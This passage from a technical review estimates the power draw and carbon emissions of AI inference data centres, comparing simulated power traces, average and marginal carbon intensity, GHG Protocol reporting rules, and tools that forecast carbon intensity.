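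These errors come from new power traces of models and GPUs that were already in the training data, so they show how accurate the method is for new traffic, but not for new hardware. Wilkins and colleagues measured each set-up at seven arrival rates, five times each, for about ten minutes at a time. This takes roughly six hours per set-up, which is reasonable for a planner who can rent one server before ordering hundreds.

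They also compared the method with simpler ones, using Llama 3.1 70B on A100s:

| Method | Error in GPU energy |
|---|---|
| Rated power at all times | 244% |
| Average power from the training data | 17% |
| Look-up table | 14% |
| Simulated trace | 6% |

The 6% is slightly above the limit of 5% for dense models because that limit applies to averages over several set-ups.

Vercellino and colleagues use a different method, DIPLOEE. To find how many copies of the model to run, it divides the expected requests per second by the most that one copy can handle without unacceptable delay. It then assigns each server a power profile measured at the matching request rate. If there aren't enough servers, it records the excess requests as unserved, so the planner can also see whether the site is too small.

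### A site with 240 servers

Wilkins and colleagues applied their method to an imaginary site with 240 servers, each running Llama 3.1 70B on eight A100s. The traffic came from one day of coding requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud in May 2024, shifted by a random amount of time for each server. They assumed a PUE of 1.3.

| | Rated power | Mean power | Look-up table | Simulated trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
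| Peak (MW) | 1.19 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Average (MW) | 1.19 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Largest change in 15 minutes (MW) | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Sizing the grid connection by rated power would mean asking for 1.19 megawatts, nearly 60% more than the simulated peak of 0.75 megawatts. Measurements support the view that estimating energy use from rated power gives far too high a figure. The university cluster that Lei and colleagues monitored used 41.6% of the energy its GPUs would have used at rated power.

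The mean-power method assumes that every server always draws the average power from the training runs. In the table by Wilkins and colleagues, it gives 0.85 megawatts for a site that averages 0.63, which is 35% too high and above even the simulated peak, although they write that the method underestimates the average. The training runs included rates of up to four requests a second, so their servers were probably busier than the ones at the site. A benchmark average is useful only if the benchmark's traffic resembles the real traffic.

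The 0.75 megawatts also depend heavily on two assumptions. The constant 1 kilowatt per server, multiplied by the PUE, adds up to 0.31 megawatts across the site, or half of its average power. At 1.5 kilowatts per server, the peak would be 0.91 megawatts. One kilowatt may well be too low, because Vercellino and colleagues cite a measured peak of 8.4 kilowatts for an H100 server during training. Its eight GPUs have a combined rating of 5.6 kilowatts, which leaves about 2.8 kilowatts for everything else.

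The other assumption is a PUE of 1.3. With Google's average of 1.09, the peak would be 0.63 megawatts. The estimate also uses a constant PUE, although PUE varies with the weather. Cooling usually needs the most power on hot afternoons, and the simulated site was also busiest in the afternoon.

Even the rated-power figure of 1.19 megawatts is questionable. If each server has eight A100s at 400 watts each, plus 1 kilowatt for the rest of the server, the site would draw 1.31 megawatts.

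The group simulated a single day and had no real site to compare the result with. A grid connection has to cover the busiest day over many years, so a planner should run the simulation with the heaviest traffic expected and allow for future growth.

### Fitting more servers on the same supply

Because servers rarely all peak together, an operator can install more of them than the supply could support at full rated power, a practice called oversubscription. In a separate test, Wilkins and colleagues simulated a row of racks with a 600-kilowatt limit. The row could hold 23 racks if each drew its rated power, but their simulated peak was only about 250 kilowatts. In the simulation, 57 racks stayed within the limit, with a peak of about 580 kilowatts.

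That is 148% more racks, but part of the gain comes from a higher rated power than in the 240-server case. A limit of 23 racks works out to about 26 kilowatts per rack, or 6.5 kilowatts per server with four servers to a rack. In the 240-server case, 1.19 megawatts for the whole site works out to 3.8 kilowatts per server. At that rated power, the limit would be 39 racks, and 57 racks would be 46% more.

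The gain also depends on servers being busy at different times. If ρ is the correlation between the power of any two servers, and *N* is the number of servers, then

**variation of the site = variation of one server × √((1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ) ÷ *N*)**

where variation means the standard deviation divided by the average. In the 240-server simulation, variation was 0.583 for one server and 0.127 for the site. With completely independent servers, the formula gives 0.038 for the site. The reported 0.127 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.04, presumably because all the servers follow the same daily cycle. (This is approximate, because the site figure uses 15-minute averages.) A correlation of 0.2 would double the site's variation to 0.26, and with a correlation of 1 there would be no smoothing at all.

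A news event or a failure at another site could easily raise the correlation by sending users to every server at once. Wilkins and colleagues expect agents to raise it too, because one finished call can set off several more. Even at 3.8 kilowatts per server, 57 racks running at full power would draw about 870 kilowatts, far above the 600-kilowatt limit.

Operators therefore combine oversubscription with power caps, which slow the chips down when total power gets too close to the limit. *Lit Silicon* (2025) describes oversubscription as widespread in production, with more room for it in inference than in training. Vercellino and colleagues cite a study of cloud servers that found 21% headroom for inference but only 3% for training, where the chips work in step and peak together. POLCA, a control system from the same study, made room for about 30% more capacity with little slowing. These figures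 are a safer starting point than the 57 racks because they come from measurements of cloud servers, though a lightly used service may have more headroom.

### Which output each user needs

To estimate annual emissions, a planner needs the energy used over a year. If every day resembled the simulated one, the 240-server site would use 0.63 megawatts × 8,760 hours, or about 5,500 megawatt-hours. At the US average of 350 gCO2e/kWh, that is about 1,930 tonnes of CO2e. The mean-power method would give 2,610 tonnes, and using rated power would give 3,650. Small errors in the timing of each peak hardly change the annual total. A calculation that uses hourly carbon intensity requires hourly energy figures, but nothing finer.

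Engineers choosing cables, transformers and cooling need to know the peaks in power draw and how long they last, which an annual average doesn't show. They need these figures for each rack and row as well as for the site, because one row can overload while the site's total is well within its limit. Designing power caps requires data at even shorter intervals, since the controls have to react within seconds or less.

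The electricity utility needs to know the peak demand at the grid connection and how fast demand rises and falls, known as the ramps. In the simulated case, the largest ramp was 0.11 megawatts in 15 minutes, about 15% of the peak. That is trivial for a small site, but on a 750-megawatt campus with the same pattern it would be 110 megawatts, and power stations would have to make up the difference.

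The simulated traces include only ramps caused by users' requests. Protective equipment can cause much faster ramps by disconnecting servers from a disturbed grid. After a fault on a high-voltage line in Virginia in 2024, data-centre demand fell by 1.5 gigawatts within 82 seconds, according to a report that Vercellino and colleagues cite.

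## Average, marginal and long-run carbon intensity

At the US average of 350 gCO2e/kWh, the simulated 240-server site would emit about 1,930 tonnes a year. That figure is the site's share of emissions from every power station on the grid, including many that would run the same way without it. To estimate how a decision would change emissions, a planner needs a marginal rate, and the appropriate one depends on how long the change lasts.

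### One megawatt-hour with three different emissions

Take an invented grid with a demand of 1,000 megawatts both at noon and in the evening. The operator runs the cheapest plants first, in the order of this table:

| Plants | Emissions (g/kWh) | Output at noon (MW) | Output in the evening (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, solar and nuclear | 0 | 500 | 300 |
| Efficient gas plants (300 MW available) | 400 | 300 | 300 |
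| Coal plants (300 MW available) | 900 | 200 | 300 |
| Gas turbines (200 MW available) | 600 | 0 | 100 |

At noon the plants emit 300 tonnes an hour, and in the evening 450. Suppose a data centre uses one more megawatt-hour at noon.

- **Average:** 300 tonnes divided by 1,000 megawatt-hours is 300 kilograms.
- **Short-run marginal:** Everything cheaper than coal is already running at full output, so a coal plant supplies the extra electricity and emits 900 kilograms.
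- **Long-run marginal:** Suppose the data centre uses an extra megawatt in every hour for 15 years. Developers then have a reason to build new plants, and an old one may stay open longer. If new wind and solar farms supply half of the electricity, gas plants 40%, and a coal plant that would otherwise have closed 10%, each megawatt-hour causes 250 kilograms.

Average intensity is the right figure for dividing existing emissions among consumers, because the shares add up to the real total. Applying the marginal rate at noon to every consumer would give 900 tonnes, three times what the plants emitted.

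The short-run rate is the right one to use when moving a task by a few hours. Moving a megawatt-hour of demand from noon to the evening switches its supply from coal to gas and cuts emissions by 300 kilograms. The same move would seem to add 150 kilograms if calculated with the average figures.

The long-run rate is suited to deciding whether to open a site, but it depends on a forecast of what other people will build. If the coal plant supplied 40% of the new demand and wind and solar only 20%, the rate would be 520 kilograms, well above the average.

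### Location-based and market-based reporting

Most companies report their emissions under the rules of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol), which call the emissions from purchased electricity "Scope 2". The GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains that the Scope 2 rules date from 2015 and require two figures. Neither figure uses a marginal rate. The location-based figure uses the average intensity of the grids where the company operates, and the market-based figure depends on which electricity the company has paid for, usually through contracts or certificates from clean generators.

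Market-based and location-based figures can differ greatly. Suppose the 240-server site uses 5,500 megawatt-hours a year and its owner buys certificates for the same amount of solar power. With annual matching, the market-based figure is zero, while the location-based figure is still about 1,930 tonnes.

Hourly matching would count only the solar power generated in the hours when the site used it. Suppose that came to 2,000 megawatt-hours (an invented but plausible amount for a site that runs all night). At an emission rate of 400 g/kWh for the other 3,500, the market-based figure would be 1,400 tonnes, with no change to the servers or the solar farm.

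### The revision of the GHG Protocol's rules

In October 2025, the GHG Protocol proposed that large organisations match clean power to their electricity use hour by hour. The generator would also have to be located where it could plausibly deliver electricity to the consumer. Smaller organisations could continue with annual matching, and a legacy clause would protect existing contracts. For electricity not covered by a contract, companies would use the "residual mix", which is the emission rate of power that nobody has claimed, or a fossil-fuel rate if no residual mix was available.

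The consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, and support for hourly matching was low. Companies and industry groups were among the most opposed, while non-profit groups and academics were split. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of the responses, so the low support partly reflects who answered.

The disagreement is largely about what makes developers build clean power. One side argues that purchases lead to new clean capacity only under strict rules about when and where the electricity is generated and whether the generator is new. The other argues that annual matching with few geographic limits brings in more buyers and therefore more money.

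In July 2026, the GHG Protocol's standards board discussed having a separate metric for each view. According to the minutes (GHG Protocol, *Independent Standard Board*, 2026), a large majority supported the idea in an informal poll, but the board made no formal decision and left open whether companies would have to report both metrics. A working group is now developing the details.

Trellis, a news site, reports that a consultation draft is due in the second quarter of 2027, and the GHG Protocol plans to publish the final standard in 2028. Other rules on clean-power claims may change too. *Could new SBTi standards force corporates to overhaul their clean power claims?* (Holder, 2026) reports that guidance on validating 100% renewable targets could significantly affect how companies describe their climate action.

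The location-based method will stay, but the proposal would require companies to use the most precise emission factor that is free, public and credible. A site that opens in 2028 could easily spend most of its life under rules that are not yet final. A planner who keeps an hourly energy forecast can recalculate the market-based figure under either approach.

### The argument for marginal rates

Supporters of marginal rates argue that only these rates measure how a decision changes emissions. *A Guide to Reducing Carbon Emissions through Data Center Geographical Load Shifting* (Lindberg, Abdennadher and colleagues, 2021) proposes that data centres use locational marginal rates to decide where to run their work. A locational marginal rate is a short-run marginal rate for one place. It accounts for the limits on power lines, so it can differ between two sites on the same grid.

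Average intensity can be a misleading guide to when to use electricity if a grid has more renewable power than it can use. On 10 June 2021, California's average was lowest in the late afternoon, but grid operators were curtailing (switching off) much more wind and solar power earlier in the day. A data centre that followed the average would have moved work away from the hours with spare clean power. *ElectricityEmissions.jl* (Gorka, Rhodes and Roald, 2024) gives this example and also tests the competing signals against one another. Roald also worked on the 2021 proposal.

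The test used a synthetic grid in the south-western United States with 73 connection points, 158 generators and a year of hourly data. Gorka and colleagues added four data centres of 250 megawatts each, which together used slightly over 20% of the electricity. The test had three steps:

1. A model of the electricity market decides which generators run in each hour, and the software calculates each carbon signal.
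2. The data centres move work between sites and hours to minimise their emissions according to one signal. Each can raise or lower its power by up to 20%, but their combined energy use over a day can't change.
3. The market model runs again with the new demand, which gives the real change in the grid's emissions.

| Signal the data centres followed | Change in the grid's real emissions | Change in emissions assigned to the data centres |
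|---|---|---|
| Locational marginal | −1.00% | −0.90% |
| Average | +0.33% | −3.72% |
| Locational average | −0.02% | −4.14% |
| Adjusted locational marginal | +0.03% | −4.62% |

The locational average traces power from generators to consumers, assuming that flows mix in proportion wherever lines meet. The adjusted marginal rate raises or lowers the marginal rate by the same amount everywhere so that consumers' shares of emissions add up to the actual total.

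Only the locational marginal rate led to a meaningful cut in the grid's emissions. With the other three signals, the data centres could report a fall of around 4%, but nearly all of it came from assigning emissions to other consumers. A company that reports by average intensity therefore has an incentive to shift work in ways that lower its reported emissions without reducing the grid's.

The marginal rate was much less reliable for estimating how much the shifting would save. The marginal rates from before the data centres moved any work implied a saving of 329,000 tonnes, but the real saving was 159,000. Moving that much demand changed which generators were marginal, so the original rates no longer applied. Using the marginal rate to account for the grid's total emissions also gave the wrong result, 33.0 million tonnes when the grid emitted 15.8 million.

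*Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (Cote and Sun, 2025) reports better results on a larger model of the western US grid. In its experiments with shifting data-centre work, emissions changed by close to 90% of the predicted amount. Both studies are simulations in which the researchers know exactly how the grid will respond, whereas a planner doesn't know this for a real grid.

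### The July 2025 critique

Wiesner and Kao (2025), in *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity*, argue that the metric is poor both for accounting and for helping the grid use spare power. They object to using it for accounting because nobody can observe a marginal rate. Meters record what each power station generates, not what it would have generated if one data centre had used slightly less power. Providers therefore estimate the rate with models trained on past prices and grid behaviour, and outsiders can't check the result. WattTime, a major provider of these estimates, acknowledges that there is no ground truth to compare them with.

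Electricity Maps, a company that sells carbon-intensity data, has stopped offering marginal rates for similar reasons. In *The challenges of validating marginal signals*, it compares two marginal signals for the same grid on 1 January 2024. According to one, a consumer should have moved work from 3 am to 5 pm, but the other would have led to a contradictory decision. Electricity Maps has an interest in the dispute because it sells a competing average signal, but the disagreement between the two marginal signals is still a serious problem for anyone choosing a provider.

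Supporters of marginal rates mostly concede the point about accounting. Gorka and colleagues also conclude that marginal rates are hard to use for accounting, and *Synergies between AI Computing and Power Systems* (Pourahmadi, Corradi and Pinson, 2025) reports that the GHG Protocol voted against pursuing them for that purpose. Corradi also wrote some of Electricity Maps' posts against marginal rates. The main disagreement is over whether to use them for scheduling.

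Wiesner and Kao make two more objections, using a toy grid with solar, coal and gas. In the early morning, the coal plants can't reduce their output quickly enough, so they generate more power than consumers need. Extra demand at that time would cause no extra emissions, but the marginal rate in their example is high because coal is the marginal source. They also point out that the rate doesn't show how much power a consumer can add before a different plant has to respond.

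The coal objection depends on how the provider calculates the rate. If the coal plants would burn the same fuel anyway, extra demand doesn't change emissions, and a correctly calculated rate is zero. A provider that looks up the emission factor of the marginal fuel would get the rate wrong. The objection about quantity is stronger. The test on the synthetic grid supports it, because the real saving was half the predicted one.

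Electricity Maps' *Optimizing electricity consumption with a marginal signal* gives another example. In early January 2024, WattTime's marginal rate for PJM, the largest US grid operator, was lowest when there was least renewable power. Such a pattern can be correct, even though it looks absurd. In the invented grid above, the marginal rate is also lower in the evening, when there is less wind and solar power, because gas turbines have replaced coal plants as the next to respond. But nobody can show that this happened in PJM without a way to check the estimate.

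Wiesner and Kao would rather have grid operators publish the amount of excess power, which is the electricity generators could supply without burning more fuel. California already publishes hourly curtailment, and Great Britain, Australia and parts of continental Europe publish similar data. Excess power is easier to check than a marginal rate, and it shows how much power is available. But it can't help a planner choose between two hours that have none, such as noon and evening in the invented grid. Moving the work between those hours would still save a third of its emissions.

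### How large changes in demand affect the marginal rate

Shi and Yan (2026), in *One number per hour is not enough*, measured how quickly the marginal rate becomes inaccurate as a change in demand grows. Their November 2026 study covers PJM, whose territory includes most of Virginia and the world's largest concentration of data centres.

Shi and Yan used official hourly records for 2025 from about 700 fossil-fuel units, showing which were running and how much CO2 each emitted. In a model, they ran the units in order of cost to meet observed demand plus the demand of an imaginary data-centre campus. They then raised or lowered the campus's power by 50 megawatts to 1 gigawatt and compared the resulting change in emissions with the marginal rate.

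In one hour in January, the marginal unit was a coal plant emitting 960 g/kWh. For a 100-megawatt increase in demand, the coal plant could supply only 47.5 megawatts, and a gas plant emitting 400 g/kWh supplied the rest. The increase therefore caused emissions of about 660 g/kWh, which the marginal rate overstated by 45%. For a 100-megawatt decrease, the marginal rate was exact because the coal plant could reduce its output by the full amount.

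| Increase in demand | Hours in which the marginal rate was off by more than 10% (lowest and highest month) |
|---|---|
| 50 MW | 7–12% |
| 100 MW | 15–21% |
| 300 MW | 28–50% |
| 1 GW | 42–83% |

For the 1-gigawatt ramp, the figure was 42% in July and 60% to 83% in the other eleven months. In July, more of the increase came from gas turbines and older gas plants, whose emission rates lie between those of coal and efficient gas plants. In winter, the response alternated between coal and efficient gas plants, so each switch changed the emission rate substantially. The median error for this ramp was about 6% in July and 17–33% in the other months.

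Shi and Yan propose a "directional carbon intensity", calculated for a specific size and direction of change:

**directional intensity = change in the grid's emissions ÷ change in demand**

For a very small change, this equals the marginal rate. In the invented grid at noon, the coal plants have 100 megawatts of spare capacity. A data centre that adds 150 megawatts of demand would use all of that and 50 megawatts from the gas turbines, so the intensity is (100 × 900 + 50 × 600) ÷ 150 = 800 g/kWh. If it reduces its demand by 150 megawatts, only the coal plants cut their output and the intensity is 900 g/kWh.

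Grid operators could calculate these figures by running their existing models once more for each size and direction. That would answer the objection that a marginal rate doesn't include a quantity, but the result still couldn't be observed, because the calculation compares the real grid with one that never existed.

The percentages are less certain than they look. The model ignores the limits on power lines, and Shi and Yan expect that including them would make the marginal rate fail more often. Coal is also the marginal fuel in 45–49% of hours in the model, while PJM's published rate for a data-centre area in Virginia was at the level of coal only 21–28% of the time. The study is good evidence that large ramps span plants with very different emissions, but not of what happened in a particular hour.

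Few planners need to worry about ramps this large. The 240-server site's largest ramp, 0.11 megawatts, would rarely use up a power station's spare capacity. Even a 50-megawatt change has an emissions rate within 10% of the marginal rate in about nine hours out of ten. Planners more often have trouble knowing the marginal rate in advance. PJM publishes a new value every five minutes, and in January and July 2025 consecutive values fell in the same broad band (negative, gas, intermediate or coal) less than half the time.

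### Why location-based figures can understate a new campus's emissions

In the same model, a campus causes much higher emissions than it reports. If a campus used an extra 100 megawatts throughout January, the grid would emit 48,250 more tonnes of CO2, but the campus would report only 25,780 of them under the location-based method. This is because the method uses a regional average that includes nuclear, hydro and renewable plants, which hardly respond to new demand. Over the year, other consumers would report 47–59% of the emissions the campus caused.

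Shi and Yan suggest that companies report both numbers. This seems sensible for a single month, but the calculation shouldn't be extended to the life of a campus because it assumes a fixed set of power stations, and 100 megawatts of permanent demand gives developers a reason to build more. The model's heavy reliance on coal may also exaggerate the gap between the two numbers.

The siting test by Cote and Sun has a similar limit. As Shi and Yan describe it, Cote and Sun added a 200-megawatt load at a random place and hour 1,000 times, and the total increase in emissions was 114% of what the marginal rates had predicted. Errors in individual trials partly cancelled out. This is reassuring about using marginal rates to estimate the immediate effect of choosing a site, but each trial covered a single hour on an existing grid, so the test couldn't include power plants that would be built or closed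 because of the new demand.

### Projecting intensity over a site's lifetime

Estimating the emissions of a site that will run for ten years requires a carbon intensity for each year. Day-ahead forecasting models cover too short a period, and last year's average is accurate only if the grid doesn't change. The next table shows what the 240-server site would emit over ten years if its electricity use stayed the same and the grid's intensity started at 350 gCO2e/kWh, then changed at each of four invented rates.

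| Yearly change in average intensity | Intensity in year 10 (gCO2e/kWh) | Emissions over 10 years (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Rises 2% | 418 | 21,100 |
| No change | 350 | 19,250 |
| Falls 5% | 221 | 15,400 |
| Falls 10% | 136 | 12,500 |

If carbon intensity fell 10% a year, assuming it stayed constant would overestimate total emissions by 54%. That is a larger error than most of the energy predictors make on an unfamiliar model. Projections of carbon intensity depend on fuel prices, government policy and how quickly developers can connect new plants, so the planner should calculate total emissions for the highest and lowest credible scenarios as well as the central one.

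Projected intensities can also change which location is best. Suppose one grid starts at 400 g/kWh and falls 12% a year, while another stays at 300 g/kWh. The second is cleaner for the first three years, but the first averages about 240 g/kWh over ten years. The choice depends on how long the site will operate, because the first grid's cumulative emissions don't fall below the second's until the sixth year.

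These examples use projected average rates, which suit forecasts of what the company will report under the location-based method. To compare the effects of opening a site in two regions, the planner needs projected long-run marginal rates, which can change differently from the averages. Shi and Yan point out that if a country closes some of its coal plants but coal plants still meet new demand near the data centres, the average will fall while the emissions from the data centres' ramps in demand stay as high as before.

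## Forecasting carbon intensity hours and days ahead

A planner doesn't need tomorrow's carbon intensity to estimate a site's emissions over ten years. But some plans assume that flexible work, such as overnight document processing, will run in the cleanest hours, which the operator will have to pick from a forecast. Before deployment, the planner can replay old forecasts to see how often they would have led to a good choice of hours. Most published tools predict average rather than marginal intensity.

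### How a forecast works

Carbon intensity changes when the mix of power stations changes. Wind and solar output vary with the weather, and demand varies with the time of day, the temperature and the working week. Imports bring in electricity from neighbouring grids with a different mix, and when a large plant breaks down, others have to replace it. *LiteCast* (Joseph, Savadi and Souza, 2025) reports that intensity can range from 20 to nearly 600 gCO2e/kWh in Denmark, which relies heavily on wind, but only from 219 to 370 in California.

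The basic forecast for one hour takes three steps:

1. Predict how much electricity each type of power station will generate.
2. Multiply each amount by an emission factor, which is the emissions per kilowatt-hour from that source.
3. Add up the emissions and divide by the total generation.

The next table does this for an invented grid, with emission factors from Maji, Shenoy and Sitaraman (2022), in *CarbonCast*.

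| Source | Predicted output (MWh) | Emission factor (g/kWh) | Emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 4,000 | 370 | 1,480 |
| Coal | 1,000 | 760 | 760 |
| Wind | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | | **2,240** |

The forecast carbon intensity is 2,240 tonnes divided by 10,000 megawatt-hours, or 224 g/kWh. If wind then supplies a third less than predicted and gas plants fill the gap, the actual intensity is 261 g/kWh, so the forecast was 14% too low. Losing 1,000 megawatts of nuclear power would have the same effect, but could not be predicted from a weather forecast.

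On a grid that gets 90% of its electricity from gas and 10% from wind, the same one-third shortfall in wind would cause an error of less than 4%.

### CarbonCast and three later tools

CarbonCast, the usual point of comparison, forecasts carbon intensity four days ahead in two stages. First, a separate neural network for each electricity source predicts that source's output. A second network then combines these predictions with weather forecasts and past carbon intensity. It replaces the simple division above because that formula gives each source a fixed weight, even when its predicted output is unreliable or missing. The average error (MAPE) across six US and European grids was about 10%.

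*EnsembleCI* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, May 2025) introduced a method that predicts carbon intensity directly, without separate predictions for each energy source. The method trains two sets of decision trees and a neural network, feeds their predictions into a second round of training and takes a weighted average of the results.

LiteCast returns to predicting each source separately, but with a simple statistical formula. The formula uses the source's output an hour earlier and a day earlier, recent forecast errors, and forecasts of weather and demand. It needs only seven days of history, so an operator can refit it whenever new data arrive.

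*CarbonX* (Maji, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses time-series foundation models, which are large models trained to continue many kinds of numerical series. Given a grid's past carbon intensity, such a model can forecast future values without information about power stations, even if it was never trained on that grid.

| Tool | Main inputs | Grids tested | Horizon | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
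| CarbonCast | Output by source, past intensity, weather forecasts | 6 | 4 days | 10% |
| EnsembleCI | The same, plus time and date | 11 | 4 days | 5.9% on day 1, 9.6% on day 4 |
| LiteCast | A week of output by source, weather and demand forecasts | 50 | Up to 7 days | 9% to 49% in the four grids reported |
| CarbonX | Past intensity | 214 | 4 days, tested up to 21 | 15.8% over 4 days |

The tools were tested on different grids and years, so the last column can't be used to rank them. On the same 13 grids, the four-day error was 7.8% for EnsembleCI, 8.4% for CarbonCast and 9.6% for the best version of CarbonX. A weighted moving average of past values, which anyone can calculate in a spreadsheet, had an error of 11.5%.

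A forecast's accuracy can depend as much on the inputs as on the tool. CarbonCast's four-day error for Germany was 11.7% in the CarbonX comparison, but the daily errors Yan and colleagues report for it average 17.2%, although both tests cover the second half of 2021. Yan and colleagues did not give CarbonCast the day-ahead generation forecasts published by outside sources such as grid operators, which may explain much of the gap.

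Foundation models are also hard to test fairly because their training data might include the test period. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (Nicolaysen, 2026) tested three newer models on nine Nordic electricity zones, using an analysis fixed in advance. Their four-day forecasts for 2025 had errors of 6.2–6.4%, compared with 7.3% and 7.6% for two conventional methods. They also did better on forecasts from the second half of October 2026, when all three were already public, but the difference was too small to be conclusive with only 14 start dates.

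A planner can also buy forecasts. In *New 72-hour grid forecasts*, Corradi announced a three-day service from Electricity Maps that covers more than 100 zones. According to Maji and colleagues, the service's accuracy on each grid isn't public, so a buyer should save the forecasts for a few months and compare them with the actual carbon intensity.

### Errors by the fourth day

Forecasts get worse with time, partly because weather forecasts do. EnsembleCI also feeds its prediction for the first day into its prediction for the second, and so on, which carries early mistakes forward. These are some of the results from Yan and colleagues:

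| Grid | Main sources | EnsembleCI, day 1 | EnsembleCI, day 4 | CarbonCast, day 1 | CarbonCast, day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Paso Electric (Texas and New Mexico) | Gas, solar | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| PJM (eastern US) | Gas, nuclear, coal | 2.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 6.9% |
| Poland | Coal, wind, gas | 3.4% | 5.0% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| California | Gas, solar, hydro | 6.7% | 10.2% | 9.6% | 15.9% |
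| Sweden | Hydro, nuclear, wind | 6.8% | 10.4% | 8.9% | 15.0% |
| Germany | Wind, coal, solar | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.5% | 24.7% |
| Spain | Wind, nuclear, solar | 11.4% | 25.6% | 13.9% | 25.8% |
| *Average of all 11 grids* | | 5.9% | 9.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |

El Paso Electric gets 90% of its power from gas, and its carbon intensity is almost as predictable on the fourth day of a forecast as on the first. In Spain, where wind, solar and hydro supply 57% of power, EnsembleCI's error more than doubles from the first day to the fourth.

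However, percentages exaggerate forecast errors on clean grids. Sweden's carbon intensity averaged 23 g/kWh in 2024, so its 10% error is only about 2 g/kWh. Poland's averages 704 g/kWh, so its 5% error is about 35 g/kWh, slightly more than Spain's 26% error on an average of 125 g/kWh. For the same amount of electricity, Poland's forecast can therefore misstate emissions by as much as Spain's.

Forecast error also varies by season. When Li, Liu and Ding ran CarbonCast on California's grid in *Uncertainty-Aware Decarbonization for Datacenters* (2024), the error was about twice as large in a sample winter week as in weeks in summer and autumn.

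CarbonX's error rose from 6.6% for one-day forecasts to 9.8% for four-day and 11.9% for 21-day forecasts. These appear to be averages over the whole forecast, so the error on day 21 itself would be higher than 11.9%.

### Prediction intervals

A prediction interval shows how far off a forecast might be, which a single number doesn't. It gives a range and how often the true value should fall inside it.

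CarbonX builds its 95% intervals from its past errors, a method called conformal prediction. Suppose it forecasts 300 g/kWh for 3 pm tomorrow. It takes the errors for the same hour of the forecast over the previous 75 days and finds the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. If those are −40 and +70 (invented figures), the interval is 260 to 370 g/kWh. For the fourth day of a forecast, the newest errors it can use come from a forecast made three days earlier, because later forecasts can't be fully checked yet. With only 75 past errors, each end of the interval depends on about two extreme days, so it can change abruptly.

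To check a 90% interval, a planner collects many old forecasts and counts the hours in which the true value fell inside the interval. The count should be about 900 out of 1,000 hours, and if it is only 800, the intervals are too narrow. The hours should come from many different weeks, because one badly predicted storm can put a whole day outside the interval. Counting separately for each season and each number of days ahead also helps, because intervals that are too wide in summer and too narrow in winter can still average 90% coverage.

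| Test | Target | Share of true values inside |
|---|---|---|
| CarbonX, 13 grids, four days ahead | 95% | 96.2% |
| Li and colleagues, California | 90% | 92.4% |
| Li and colleagues, Texas | 90% | 92.0% |
| Li and colleagues, New England | 90% | 90.9% |
| Nicolaysen, four methods, nine Nordic zones | 90% | 90.5–92.1% |

All of these meet their targets, but CarbonX does so with very wide intervals. Their width averages 54% of the true value, ranging from 22% in Florida to 104% in Germany. When the true value in Germany is 300 g/kWh, the interval might run from 150 to 460, which is little help in choosing between two hours.

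Li and colleagues had an easier test because their method updates the interval every hour using the previous hour's error, which an operator planning tomorrow's work doesn't have yet. Nicolaysen's figures come from the 14 start dates in October 2026.

### Errors in the data themselves

Forecasters measure their errors against published carbon intensity figures, which are also estimates. A 90% prediction interval should therefore contain the published figure 90% of the time, but it may contain the true carbon intensity at a different rate.

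Emission factors are one source of error. The factors in the first table cover only the burning of fuel. With life-cycle factors, which also count building the plants and producing the fuel, the same invented grid has an intensity of 284 g/kWh instead of 224. That difference is larger than the effect of losing a third of the wind. CarbonCast also uses one factor for all coal plants, although their emissions per kWh differ.

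Imported electricity is hard to trace because the exporting grid may itself be importing. CarbonCast leaves imports out, while Electricity Maps and others trace them from grid to grid, much as is done to calculate the locational average.

Records of electricity generation have gaps and contradictions. *Open-data based carbon emission intensity signals for electricity generation in European countries* (2021) found that European records for individual generating units didn't match the records for each type of generation. The records by type didn't match the same body's official annual totals, and those totals didn't match figures from the EU's statistics office.

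Filling gaps in the data can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. In Nicolaysen's October 2026 test, 54.5% of the hours in one Norwegian zone were missing and had to be filled in. In another zone, the filled record was 24 g/kWh for the whole period, so all but one of the methods had an error of exactly zero. A similar problem may make CarbonX look more accurate in Africa and Asia, where its average errors are below 5%. Maji and colleagues attribute these low errors to steady fossil-fuel generation. But more than a third of their 214 grids have no data on the mix of sources, so some of the "true" values are probably smooth estimates too.

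*Investigating the Impact of CI-Source Sensitivity in Carbon-Aware Resource Management Systems* (Ferreira, Iglesias Blanco and colleagues, November 2026) gives the best measurement of how much providers disagree. It compares hourly figures for 2024 from Electricity Maps and Wattnet, an open-source European service. Both services start from similar records and trace imports similarly.

| Site | Electricity Maps average (g/kWh) | Wattnet average (g/kWh) | Typical hourly difference (g/kWh) | Difference as a share of the Electricity Maps average |
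|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | 279 | 300 | 26.5 | 10% |
| Milan | 173 | 169 | 7.2 | 4% |
| Graz | 80 | 105 | 25.3 | 32% |
| Bern | 17 | 23 | 7.5 | 44% |
| Lyon | 15 | 22 | 6.9 | 44% |

In Graz, Bern and Lyon, the two providers' figures for past carbon intensity differ by more than EnsembleCI's average error on the fourth day of its forecasts in any of its 11 grids. The providers use different emission factors and zone maps, and handle storage and missing data differently, and neither is known to be right.

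Disagreement between providers affects an annual estimate more than forecast error does, because most of it is a steady offset at each site, while forecast errors partly cancel out over thousands of hours. The 240-server site that uses 5,500 megawatt-hours a year would emit 440 tonnes in Graz according to Electricity Maps and 579 according to Wattnet. A planner comparing locations should use one provider for all of them, then repeat the comparison with another.

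### Does a scheduler need exact values?

Joseph and colleagues argue that a scheduler mostly needs hours ranked correctly by carbon intensity. They measure this with concordance, the share of pairs of hours that the forecast orders correctly. A random forecast would score about 50%.

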